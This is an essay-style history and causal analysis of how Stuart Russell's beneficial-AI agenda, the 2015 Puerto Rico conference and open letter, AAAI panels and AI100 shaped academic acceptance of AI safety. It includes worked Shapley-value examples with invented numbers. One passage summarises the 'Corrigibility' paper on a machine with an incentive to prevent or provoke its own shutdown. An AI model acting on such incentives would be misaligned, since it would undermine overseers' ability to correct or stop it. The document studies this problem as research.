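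### Rival, mediating and common causes

The other explanations for acceptance are related to the agenda in different ways, and treating them all as competitors leads to mistakes.

A rival cause would have contributed to acceptance even if the agenda had never existed. Large language models are the clearest example, since companies built them for reasons that had nothing to do with Russell. The agenda explains less of the acceptance if rival causes would have produced much of it on their own.

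A mediating cause is one that the agenda helped bring about. If the 2015 effort helped produce the 2016 paper on concrete problems, then part of the paper's influence is also the agenda's influence. Treating the paper as a rival cause and subtracting all of its influence will usually underestimate the agenda's effect. Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, explains that if A affects both Z and the outcome, a researcher must adjust for A to measure the effect of Z, but must not adjust for Z to measure the whole effect of A. Similarly, an estimate of the 2016 paper's effect has to adjust for the agenda's influence, while an estimate of the agenda's effect has to include whatever it achieved through the paper.

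The error can also make the earlier cause look stronger. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which more education raised the overall risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points. Education reduces smoking, and smoking raises the risk, so the adjustment removed a protective effect of education. Similarly, if the agenda's publicity irritated some researchers and made them less willing to listen, an estimate that held their irritation constant would give the agenda too much credit. But when both paths push in the same direction, as they probably did with the 2016 paper, the error understates the agenda's effect.

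The agenda and acceptance may have had a common cause. Northcott gives the example of London's 1849 cholera epidemic, in which people living on higher ground had much lower rates of infection. Dirty water made people ill and was more common lower down, while altitude itself did little to protect anyone. Here the common cause may have been progress in machine learning. Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that faster progress had weakened the case for putting the question off, and Selman thought his colleagues had changed their minds because machine perception had started to work. If progress both led Russell to campaign and made other researchers more receptive to safety concerns, acceptance would have risen after the campaign began even if nobody had heard of it, so ignoring progress would overstate the agenda's effect.

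The same development can belong in more than one group. Progress in deep learning before 2013 was a common cause, because it came early enough to influence Russell, while the language models of the 2020s were a rival cause. Philanthropic money may have been partly a rival cause and partly a mediating one, depending on which grants the funders would have made without the agenda.

### What to remove

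Northcott notes that the effect of bringing a substitute into a game depends on which player comes off. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, finds a similar ambiguity in the history of physics. Arthur Eddington's Quaker beliefs gave him an unusual reason to test the theory of a German physicist, Einstein, just after the First World War, and in 1919 he measured the bending of starlight that Einstein had predicted. Whether anyone would have made the measurement that year if Eddington had not been a Quaker depends on whether one imagines him with a different religion or with no faith in humanity.

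There are at least three ways to imagine the history of AI safety without the agenda. One is to remove Russell alone. FLI still plans its conference in Puerto Rico, and somebody else, perhaps with less standing among AI researchers, drafts the open letter. Another is to remove only the written agenda, meaning Russell's published argument, the letter and the research priorities document. Russell still talks to colleagues, and FLI still brings people together and pays for research. The most drastic is to remove the whole 2015 effort, including the conference, the letter and the first academic grants. Acceptance probably falls most in this version, but much of the credit for the difference belongs to Tegmark, FLI's other organisers and its donors.

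The beneficial AI agenda includes more than its documents but less than the whole 2015 effort, so the most suitable counterfactual removes everything that Russell led from 2013 onwards, including CHAI. In this counterfactual, Russell is still a professor and textbook author, but he does not campaign on AI safety. FLI, Bostrom, AAAI's leaders and the philanthropic funders start in the same position as they did in 2013. The counterfactual should let their later actions change, because some of those actions were responses to the agenda. For example, FLI might still hold its conference but publish a different letter.

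### Dividing the credit: an example with invented numbers

Even with an agreed counterfactual, separate estimates for several causes may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose the only causes were the agenda, the concrete-problems work and language models. Suppose also that acceptance can be scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is its actual level, and that we know what score each combination of causes would have produced. All the numbers in this example are invented.

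| Causes present | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Agenda alone | 10 |
| Concrete-problems work alone | 15 |
| Language models alone | 60 |
| Agenda and concrete-problems work | 35 |
| Agenda and language models | 75 |
| Concrete-problems work and language models | 80 |
| All three | 100 |

Without the agenda, acceptance falls from 100 to 80, a loss of 20. Without the concrete-problems work the loss is 25, and without language models it is 65. These losses add up to 110, more than the total acceptance of 100, because the causes reinforce one another. The separate effects of the agenda and the concrete-problems work add up to 25, but together they produce 35. A gain that needs two causes disappears when either is missing, so the but-for test counts it twice. Public health researchers meet the same problem when they estimate how much heart disease is due to smoking, inactivity and poor diet. As *Avoidable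 Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains, the percentages can add up to more than 100, partly because some risk factors act through others.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up. It takes every order in which the causes could have arrived, records how much each one adds at the moment it arrives, and averages the results. Three causes can arrive in six orders. For the agenda, the calculation is:

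| Order of arrival | Before the agenda | After the agenda | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, concrete problems, language models | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Agenda, language models, concrete problems | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Concrete problems, agenda, language models | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Language models, agenda, concrete problems | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Concrete problems, language models, agenda | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Language models, concrete problems, agenda | 80 | 100 | 20 |

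The additions total 95, and dividing by six gives a share of about 15.8. The same procedure gives the concrete-problems work about 20.8 and language models about 63.3, and the three shares sum to 100 before rounding. The procedure also gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each, which is why Sempere prefers it to the but-for test when several people contribute to a result.

Only one of the seven inputs to these shares, the 100 for all three causes together, describes something that happened. The other six are guesses about histories that did not occur, so the shares are less precise than their decimals suggest. If the concrete-problems work and language models would have produced 95 without the agenda, instead of 80, the agenda's share drops from 15.8 to 10.8 and its but-for loss from 20 to 5. No survey or citation count could estimate that input precisely enough to distinguish 80 from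 95.

The table also assumes that the concrete-problems work could have existed without the agenda. If it could not, removing the agenda removes that work too and leaves only language models, at 60. The loss is then 40, twice the earlier figure. The numbers in the table are the same, but the concrete-problems work now counts as a mediating cause instead of a rival one.

Some of the difficulty comes from the method itself. In half of the six orders, language models arrive before the agenda, although the agenda actually came first. Sempere considers it an advantage that the shares don't depend on the actual order, because a donor can't claim more credit by waiting until others have paid. That is a good reason when dividing credit among donors, but a weaker one when explaining a sequence of events. The shares also depend on what counts as one cause. In an example of Sempere's, an Indian state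 vaccinates people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the state counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, even though the same people are vaccinated. Russell's share could likewise change depending on whether "industry" is listed as a single cause of acceptance or each laboratory is listed separately.

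### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Some historians doubt that anyone can answer questions like this. E. H. Carr called counterfactual histories "parlour games", and Richard Evans has complained that they often rest on thin evidence. Virmajoki replies that any causal explanation in history already relies on a claim about what would otherwise have happened. He thinks that tracing the consequences of a hypothetical change is harder than choosing the change. Here, too, it is much easier to imagine Russell not campaigning than to say what FLI or AAAI would then have done.

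Timing can rule out some explanations. ChatGPT cannot have caused a change in opinion that was mostly complete by 2019. But Bostrom's book, the open letter, the first large grants and the concrete-problems paper all appeared between 2014 and 2016, and surveys taken three years apart cannot separate their effects. Timing is also poor evidence against causes that work slowly, such as a new research centre.

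Researchers can say what changed their minds, but they may misremember or name the influence that reflects best on them. Scientists are not always reliable even about whether they care who gets the credit. Merton found a biography that described the surgeon William Halsted as "indifferent to matters of priority" but also printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work by about six years. Testimony is stronger evidence when it credits someone other than the speaker or the speaker's allies, and when it dates from before the outcome was known.

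Records of citations and careers do not depend on memory, and they can show whether later safety papers built on assistance games or came from researchers who trained at CHAI or held early grants. Like Mackie's investigators tracing the actual course of a fire, this method can establish that a causal chain ran from the agenda to a particular paper, but it cannot rule out that another chain would have led to the same paper. It also detects the influence of ideas better than the influence of reputation. A reviewer who took a safety paper seriously because Russell had made the subject respectable would have had no reason to cite him, so a low citation count is stronger evidence against the influence of the assistance game than against the influence of Russell's advocacy.

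Comparison comes closest to supplying the missing term in Northcott's formula, which is how much acceptance there would have been without the agenda. To estimate how many Iraqi children would have died without international sanctions, Northcott suggests looking at death rates before the sanctions and in similar countries without them. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent is a neighbouring subject that had the same advances in machine learning but no campaign like the beneficial AI agenda, and research on AI ethics is one candidate. Silva's count shows that ethics papers outnumbered safety papers at the conferences studied until 2025, so a subject concerned with the harms of AI could become normal there without Russell's argument about misspecified objectives. But ethics had its own advocates and specialist conferences, and it dealt with harms that people could already see, whereas safety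 dealt with machines that did not yet exist and may have needed more help to gain acceptance.

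## The argument that a senior insider made AI safety respectable

On the account most favourable to the beneficial AI agenda, AI safety got the help it needed from Russell's standing as a senior member of the field. The argument has four premises:

1. Before 2015, university AI researchers who took up the risks of very capable machines lost standing among their colleagues.
2. A high-status member of a field can reduce that loss by taking up the subject in public.
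3. Russell and the other early signatories of the open letter did this in 2015.
4. Researchers then worked on AI safety who would otherwise have stayed away.

If all four premises are true, the agenda caused some of the acceptance of AI safety. It was enough for researchers to stop thinking less of colleagues who studied the danger, even if Russell convinced no one that it was real. Premise 4 contains the counterfactual claim, and the other three could be true even if everyone who joined the field did so for some other reason.

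### What the subject cost a young researcher

David Krueger started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few groups then working on deep learning. He was already worried about human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026) recalls a labmate asking over drinks what would happen after AI surpassed people. He answered that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. When he began arguing the point more openly, virtually everyone he spoke to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. Bengio, one of his supervisors, thought people who worried about such things had read too much science fiction.

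Russell, a senior researcher, had told GiveWell much the same in 2014. But Krueger describes ridicule, and does not report losing a place, a paper or his supervisor's support. When he defended the worried side on the group's mailing list in early 2015, the thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio, who evidently thought the subject worth arguing about. Ridicule could still have been enough to put off students who cared less than Krueger did, and those students have not written about their experience. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore good if the loss of standing means embarrassment, but there is little evidence of damage to careers.

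### Why an insider's status might matter

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offer a reason to believe premise 2. They study organised efforts to change what a field works on, or how, against the expectations of most people in it. Such efforts are also contests over posts, money and attention. From a range of successes and failures they draw four propositions, which Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes:

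- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people object to the central tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members have places where they can spend time with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on framing its ideas so that they resonate with what people in the field already care about.

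Frickel thinks scientific ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, so a good idea is necessary but not sufficient. He told Muehlhauser that scientists are largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. The need for networks and alliances could explain why Russell had an effect that Omohundro and Yudkowsky did not.

Russell fits the first proposition almost exactly. He criticized the standard model of AI, and he had co-written the textbook that taught it. But that proposition is about how movements begin. In the theory, status is only one of several resources that help a movement succeed, so the theory supports premise 2 less directly than it first appears to.

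Frickel and Gross also offered their propositions as a starting point, and Frickel said in the interview that case studies of single movements cannot establish general rules. A good match between the theory and the movement is also less impressive than it would otherwise be, because some people in the movement knew the theory beforehand. Muehlhauser was the executive director of MIRI, which published the interview in July 2014, and he attended the Puerto Rico conference less than six months later. Frickel had suggested that the theory's most obvious users would be academics who wanted to redirect their own field, but nothing indicates that Russell or FLI used it as a plan.

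### Which introductions researchers preferred

A more direct way to examine premise 2 is to see whose writing on AI safety appeals to machine learning researchers. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 people, chosen at random from researchers with papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021. The participants rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

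A series of posts by Steinhardt ranked first. Next were a talk by Gates and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman, followed by John Schulman's essay and Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, from 2014. A talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked last. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see more empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

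These comments suggest that an AI professor had an advantage over a philosopher. However, Russell's essay did no better than pieces by less famous researchers, and Gates's talk did well although Gates was not an AI researcher. Russell's essay was also eight years old by then, and the differences come from a small pilot study.

In the online discussion of the results, one reader proposed showing people the same texts under different authors' names. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to test it. Another reader noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so participants may have preferred them because they were the least controversial. Participants were not asked whether they had changed their minds. Premise 2 remains plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect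 of an author's standing.

### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute, held their conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for it. About 80 people came, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The organisers invited no reporters, and participants agreed not to share one another's remarks without permission.

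The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a programme that gave only part of its time to loss of control. Russell gave an opening talk on the long-term future of AI, and other opening talks covered law, economics and the path to human-level AI. The session closest to his concerns was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and its panel included Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. The organisers also left time after lunch on each full day for informal discussion.

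People who seldom met had three days to talk. Dietterich and Mitchell attended, as did Ilya Sutskever of Google, several MIRI researchers, and doctoral students such as Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. This was the kind of meeting place that Frickel and Gross describe. It also brought in resources, since Musk's gift for research grants followed directly.

Russell was one of many insiders involved. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI, among them Norvig, Horvitz, Selman, the three founders of DeepMind and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. Without Russell, the conference would still have had senior people from the field. It is less clear whether any of them would have drafted the letter or kept campaigning for years afterwards.

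Conn wrote for FLI that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by the end. Nobody surveyed the participants before and after, and many of them, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn, were already concerned about AI safety. The rest had accepted an invitation to spend several days on the subject, so they may already have been open to it.

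Nate Soares of MIRI gave a similar account six months later. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalled arriving ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and instead meeting "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He thought people might come to see the conference as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. But he was writing the day before MIRI was due to begin a fundraising drive, and participants could agree that many challenges lay ahead without agreeing that superintelligence was dangerous.

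Selman is a useful check on this argument because he had spoken at the conference and contributed to the letter. Days after the letter's release, he told Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that a machine takeover was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people might try to define the problem. He tolerated the research but did not yet regard it as urgent.

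### What a signature showed

The letter had just over 70 signatures when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January. Besides Russell, the early signatories included Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Horvitz, who directed research at Microsoft; Norvig and others at Google; and all three founders of DeepMind. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also lists several people with influence over what AI researchers published, including Leslie Pack Kaelbling, founder of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and Dan Roth, editor of the *Journal of AI Research*.

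The number of signatures eventually passed 11,000, but this is weak evidence of academic opinion because anyone could sign. The reporter who covered the letter for Gizmodo in *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* added his own name, and AI Magazine noted that the signatories included filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. The names of the early signatories are much better evidence of academic opinion.

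Even those names are limited evidence, because the letter was very easy to agree with. Its signatories said that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that research on gaining the benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls" was important and timely. They presented this research as an expansion of the field of AI, which an AAAI panel had already begun. Popular Science called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, welcomed it that same week in an account that put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away.

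In a January 2015 email that he has since published, Krueger complained that the research priorities document did not convey a proper sense of urgency, and guessed that this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support". If he was right, the wording illustrates Frickel and Gross's point about framing. AI researchers already wanted their systems to work as intended, and the letter presented safety as part of that goal.

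The press departed from that framing with headlines announcing warnings of doom. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told Popular Science that the coverage alarmed her. On 28 January, the computer scientist Michael Littman responded to the headlines, calling the day when machines enslave humanity "a trope of science fiction that will likely never arrive" (Littman 2015). The publicity revived the association with science fiction that the letter's careful wording had avoided.

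Bengio's behaviour shows how little signing the letter committed anyone to. He signed it, and he also played down the danger on Canadian radio. Krueger remembers him sending the research group an article that criticised the letter. But the article was probably the Popular Science piece, since Krueger's reply quotes a line from it, and that piece criticised the journalists and praised the letter as even-handed. If so, Bengio was being consistent, because he endorsed a moderate document and then circulated an article that called it moderate.

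The signatures do show that leading researchers were willing to appear in public beside Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's staff to support a research programme that included the control of very capable machines. That is some evidence that the subject had become less embarrassing, or at least that senior people could now be associated with it without serious harm to their reputations. Krueger interpreted it in a similar way, telling his colleagues in the same email that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to win an argument, but he wrote within weeks of the conference, long before anyone could know how the field would develop.

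### Russell's standing among deep learning researchers

Premise 3 also requires that Russell's status influenced the researchers whose opinion mattered. By 2015 these were increasingly deep learning researchers. Krueger's testimony about them is the main evidence against the premise.

Krueger was excited when Russell began to speak out, and had some hope that the field was about to change. He thought the support of such an eminent academic should have ended the claim that no serious expert was worried. But the researchers he knew dismissed Russell as a figure from "good old-fashioned AI", a name for the approaches that came before machine learning took over. Journalists wanted to hear from Hinton, LeCun and Bengio instead, and all three played down the danger.

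The dismissal was unfair, since Russell had published on inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method. But a researcher's status depends on what colleagues believe, whether or not it is fair. A reviewer of *Human Compatible* at Bayesian Investor independently formed a similar impression. The reviewer granted that Russell had far more relevant prestige than any earlier author on the subject. But after skimming Russell's famous textbook, the reviewer had concluded that its ideas were popular with academics but weren't producing the interesting results, and that people would do better to read the deep learning textbook Bengio co-wrote.

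Russell also seems to have reached this audience late. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger first wrote that Russell had begun speaking publicly around the time of Bostrom's book, or perhaps up to a year later, and had received less attention. He later corrected the date to the Beijing panel of 2013. Memories of events more than ten years old can be unreliable, but the mistake also suggests that Russell's early public statements did not reach this audience, because Krueger was looking for allies at the time and would have had good reason to notice a famous one.

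Opinion among these researchers did soften. In December 2015, FLI helped organise a NIPS symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, whose speakers included LeCun, Ng and Legg. Krakovna (2015) reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that Ng changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He then said that long-term safety research did not appeal to him but that someone should be doing it. Legg thought the subject both overblown and neglected, because the media exaggerated how close the danger was while hard research problems got too little attention.

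Krueger dates the wider change in people's reactions to about 2016. Strangers at conferences no longer mocked him when he said he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said it sounded interesting and named their own topic, as they might have with any other speciality. If he asked whether they were worried themselves, they said they had not thought about it much. He came to feel that they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing more. By then Bengio had also come to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably study it, though more pressing problems came first.

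This account agrees well with the 2016 survey, in which most conference authors accepted Russell's problem as real but ranked other work above it. However, Krueger associates the new legitimacy with the concrete-problems paper and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference, both in 2016, and does not give Russell most of the credit. He also does not think that respect turned into concern. In April 2023, he was still asking why so many AI researchers played down the risk (Krueger, 2023, *Facing AI extinction*).

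Krueger is a campaigner and mainly describes his own circles, so his experience may not hold for the whole field. Researchers in older branches of AI, where Russell was more influential, may have responded differently. About 500 people heard Russell speak on the long-term future of AI at the AAAI conference in January 2015. Still, Krueger wanted Russell to succeed, which makes his report of Russell's limited influence more credible. Premise 3 is true of the letter as a public act by senior people, but it is doubtful as a claim about Russell's personal authority in the fastest-growing part of the field.

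### Who entered because of Russell

The best evidence for premise 4 would be researchers who say they took up AI safety because of Russell and would not have otherwise. Bengio, the most prominent researcher to describe the effect of Russell's work, says it did not change what he did.

Bengio read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the book made him more aware of a possible existential risk and that he understood its argument intellectually. But he still believed that AI research was on a good course and that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he continued his own work. His view changed in the winter and spring of 2023, after he had used ChatGPT and seen GPT-4. He then estimated that human-level AI was 5 to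 20 years away and began to read more about safety. His account does not include the 2015 letter, which he had signed.

Bengio already knew the argument when the evidence arrived, so the book may have prepared him to react as he did, though he doesn't say it did. It was well suited to that. The Slate Star Codex review contrasted it with Bostrom's deliberately strange scenarios and praised how normal Russell made the danger sound by starting from social media and self-driving cars and reaching superintelligence only when necessary. Russell still found plenty of resistance in 2019, and he gathered arguments from well-known AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks".

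Other early recruits had made up their minds before Russell could have influenced them. Krueger entered AI after taking Hinton's online course in late 2012, because he saw that deep learning worked and was alarmed by it. He believes only one person, Owain Evans, had entered the field before him largely out of concern about extinction. Steinhardt was advising GiveWell on the subject before the letter appeared.

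Many later recruits did not come to AI safety through Russell's advocacy. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023) reports on a study of what AI safety's funders had paid for. It describes a close network of communities, built partly through the discussion site LessWrong and the careers advice of 80,000 Hours. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its example of a typical newcomer has read Bostrom. This weakens the case that the agenda met Frickel and Gross's third condition, since others ran many of the places where recruits met the movement. MIRI's *2015 in review* (Malo, 2016) credits the growth of interest to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference together.

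The agenda may have mattered more to people who were already worried, by making it easier for them to work within universities. In 2015 Soares said in an online Q&A that he had many opportunities his predecessor had not had a year earlier, and that MIRI would engage more with mainstream academics. Russell and Selman became research advisers to MIRI that summer, which tied an organisation outside the universities to two established professors. A student who had read Bostrom and already wanted to write a thesis on AI safety still needed a supervisor who would agree to it, and Russell, Selman and Dietterich were now on record that such research was worth doing. Premise 4 is more convincing if it means that such people would otherwise have stayed out of universities, rather than out of AI safety altogether.

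## AAAI's leadership, AI100 and Bostrom's Superintelligence

Other senior figures besides Russell could have made a supervisor more willing to take on such a student. AAAI's president commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI five years before the Beijing panel, and Stanford agreed to host a permanent study seven months before the open letter. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also came out before the letter. If these would have made AI safety respectable without the agenda, then the agenda made little difference. That depends partly on whether they made it respectable to study how to control very capable machines, or only something easier to accept.

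### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

As president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Selman. Dietterich, Mitchell and Ng took part, but Russell did not. In its terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. It also asked the panel to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave.

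The participants divided into three groups, which dealt with long-term concerns and control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar, in California, in late February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and the chairs chose the site partly because of that meeting. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) explain in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

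The group on control reviewed earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical of this idea and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested explaining to people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were, and focusing on nearer-term problems. But the panellists also agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do. Some wanted technical work on the likelihood of an intelligence explosion and its risks.

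A panel of leading researchers had therefore endorsed a kind of safety research by 2009, in the same document that reassured the public. The endorsement had little visible effect. IJCAI (2009) gave the findings an hour of its programme that July, and the chairs issued an interim report in August. A book reprinted the report three years later, still in its interim version, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. Not every member became more worried by taking part. Mitchell told GiveWell in 2014 that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for decades, and in 2015 Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

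The period from 2009 to the summer of 2013 comes closest to testing what AAAI's leadership could achieve without the agenda, because the panel had reported but Russell's campaign had not begun and Bostrom's book had not been published. GiveWell's inquiries suggest that most computer scientists were still paying little attention to AI safety at the end of that period. The test is imperfect because deep learning had only just begun to succeed, and a second panel in 2015 would have had much more progress to discuss. But AAAI's leaders would also have needed a different purpose, because in 2009 they had wanted to calm concern about loss of control.

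### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

Dietterich and Horvitz both signed the open letter. About two weeks after its announcement, during AAAI's annual meeting, they responded in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to the "several luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity. They wrote that new technologies naturally produce new anxieties, and that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. A member of the online forum LessWrong posted the statement, describing it as an attempt to play down existential risk. Another member objected that this description was unfair, and the post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*.

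The longer version, which Dietterich and Horvitz published in October 2015 as *Rise of Concerns About AI*, is more favourable to long-term research. They write that computer scientists must continue to investigate how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judge the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They consider five nearer risks more important: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, poor handovers of control between machines and people, and effects on jobs and wealth.

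Their argument about machines that follow instructions literally is close to Russell's. They call this risk the Sorcerer's Apprentice, after the tale, and imagine a self-driving car that someone tells to reach the airport as quickly as possible. It might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger pedestrians. (In the January version, it drove at 300 and ran them over.) They add that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. Their remedy also resembles Russell's. They want a system to reason about what people intend, ask for directions when necessary and always remain open to feedback.

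However, they describe the problem as an old one that current research is already addressing, though not with enough effort. They also leave out the step in which a capable machine has reason to resist correction, and without that step people can simply notice the mistake and fix it. They think an intelligence explosion conflicts with the known limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. A reader could agree with the whole article and conclude that good engineering would solve Russell's problem.

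They cite ten works, including *Superintelligence* but nothing by Russell, and do not mention the letter they had signed nine months before. They recommend the AAAI panel and AI100 as models for studying long-term risk. Horvitz had started both, so he had an obvious reason to name them. Still, AAAI's leaders evidently had their own reasons for discussing the subject and did not need Russell's. They wrote in 2015 because of the previous year's publicity, to which Russell had contributed through his article with Hawking.

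### Robustness, ethics and AAAI's conferences

Dietterich gave his presidential address in February 2016 and later published it as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He was concerned with AI in high-stakes uses such as cars, power grids and weapons. He distinguished "known unknowns", uncertainties a system can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that its model leaves out. He described eight lines of research that might help, including ways for a system to detect that its model is failing.

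Dietterich's problem concerns gaps in a machine's model of the world, while Russell's concerns gaps in its objective. A machine could be robust in Dietterich's sense and still reliably pursue the wrong goal. Dietterich's address would probably have been much the same without the agenda, because he had already told GiveWell in April 2014 that keeping autonomous systems within limits was a legitimate subject. But he had a grant from FLI by 2016, so his work was not entirely separate from the 2015 effort.

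AAAI's later events followed a similar order, with ethics and robustness coming well before alignment:

| Date | AAAI event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Workshop on AI and ethics | Mostly ethics, with some work on controlling advanced AI |
| February 2018 | First conference on AI, ethics and society, with the Association for Computing Machinery | Ethics and social effects |
| January 2019 | First SafeAI workshop | Safety engineering for AI systems |
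| February 2023 | Special track on safe and robust AI at the main conference | Robustness and safety |
| February–March 2025 | Special track on AI alignment at the main conference | Alignment |

The 2015 workshop is the best evidence that AAAI would have made room for Russell's subject without him. One of its papers was *Corrigibility*, by Soares and other researchers at MIRI and FHI, about a machine with a shutdown button. Burden and colleagues explain that designers can give the machine a score for letting people press the button, but if the score is too low, the machine has reason to stop them, and if it is too high, the machine has reason to make them press it. A score that leaves the machine indifferent to shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because the machine then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless the outcome is very good.

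The paper is plainly about controlling capable machines. The workshop took place two weeks after the letter was announced, so the organisers had almost certainly accepted the paper before they could have seen how the field would respond. But workshops accept more speculative work than main conferences, and AAAI did not give alignment its own track at the main conference for another ten years. By then safety papers were already common at the main conferences. An earlier track, in 2023, is harder to dismiss as a response to events, since AAAI called for papers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. But its title combined safety with robustness, as Dietterich had been recommending.

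### The One Hundred Year Study

AI100 depended even less on the agenda. Horvitz (2014) traces it to the AAAI panel in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, saying the panel had raised more questions than a single study could easily address. He wanted a university to host a programme that would revisit those questions for a century. He approached Stanford in early 2014, and Stanford accepted in June, before *Superintelligence* was published and well before the letter. In the preface to its first report, AI100 (2016) also credits the Asilomar meeting and advances in AI. Russell's Beijing panel came early enough to have influenced Horvitz, but he does not mention it.

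Loss of control is one of 18 topics in Horvitz's memo. He asks whether a dangerous superintelligence is possible, how it might arise and what research would help people understand and prevent it. He thinks the question is worth studying because research might show that the feared outcomes are infeasible or suggest precautions. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", he writes. Under another topic he asks whether public fear could slow or stop useful AI research, which gave him a reason to study loss of control even if he thought it would never happen.

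Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted Horvitz's questions about superintelligence in their research priorities document. They could therefore tell sceptical colleagues that Stanford University and a former president of AAAI had already accepted the subject as worth studying. Some of the respectability that the agenda gave AI safety in 2015 came from AI100.

AI100's reports were much less helpful to Russell's cause than the memo. The first was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), and five of its 17 authors had served on the AAAI panel. It examines the effects of AI on city life in eight areas, such as transport, healthcare and entertainment. In its most quoted passage on danger, it dismisses the press's more fantastic predictions and states that its own panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

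The reason *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* gave was that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. Russell could have accepted this, since his argument does not require the danger to be imminent. But the panel's research recommendations concerned fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and would have given little encouragement to a student who wanted to work on controlling superintelligent machines.

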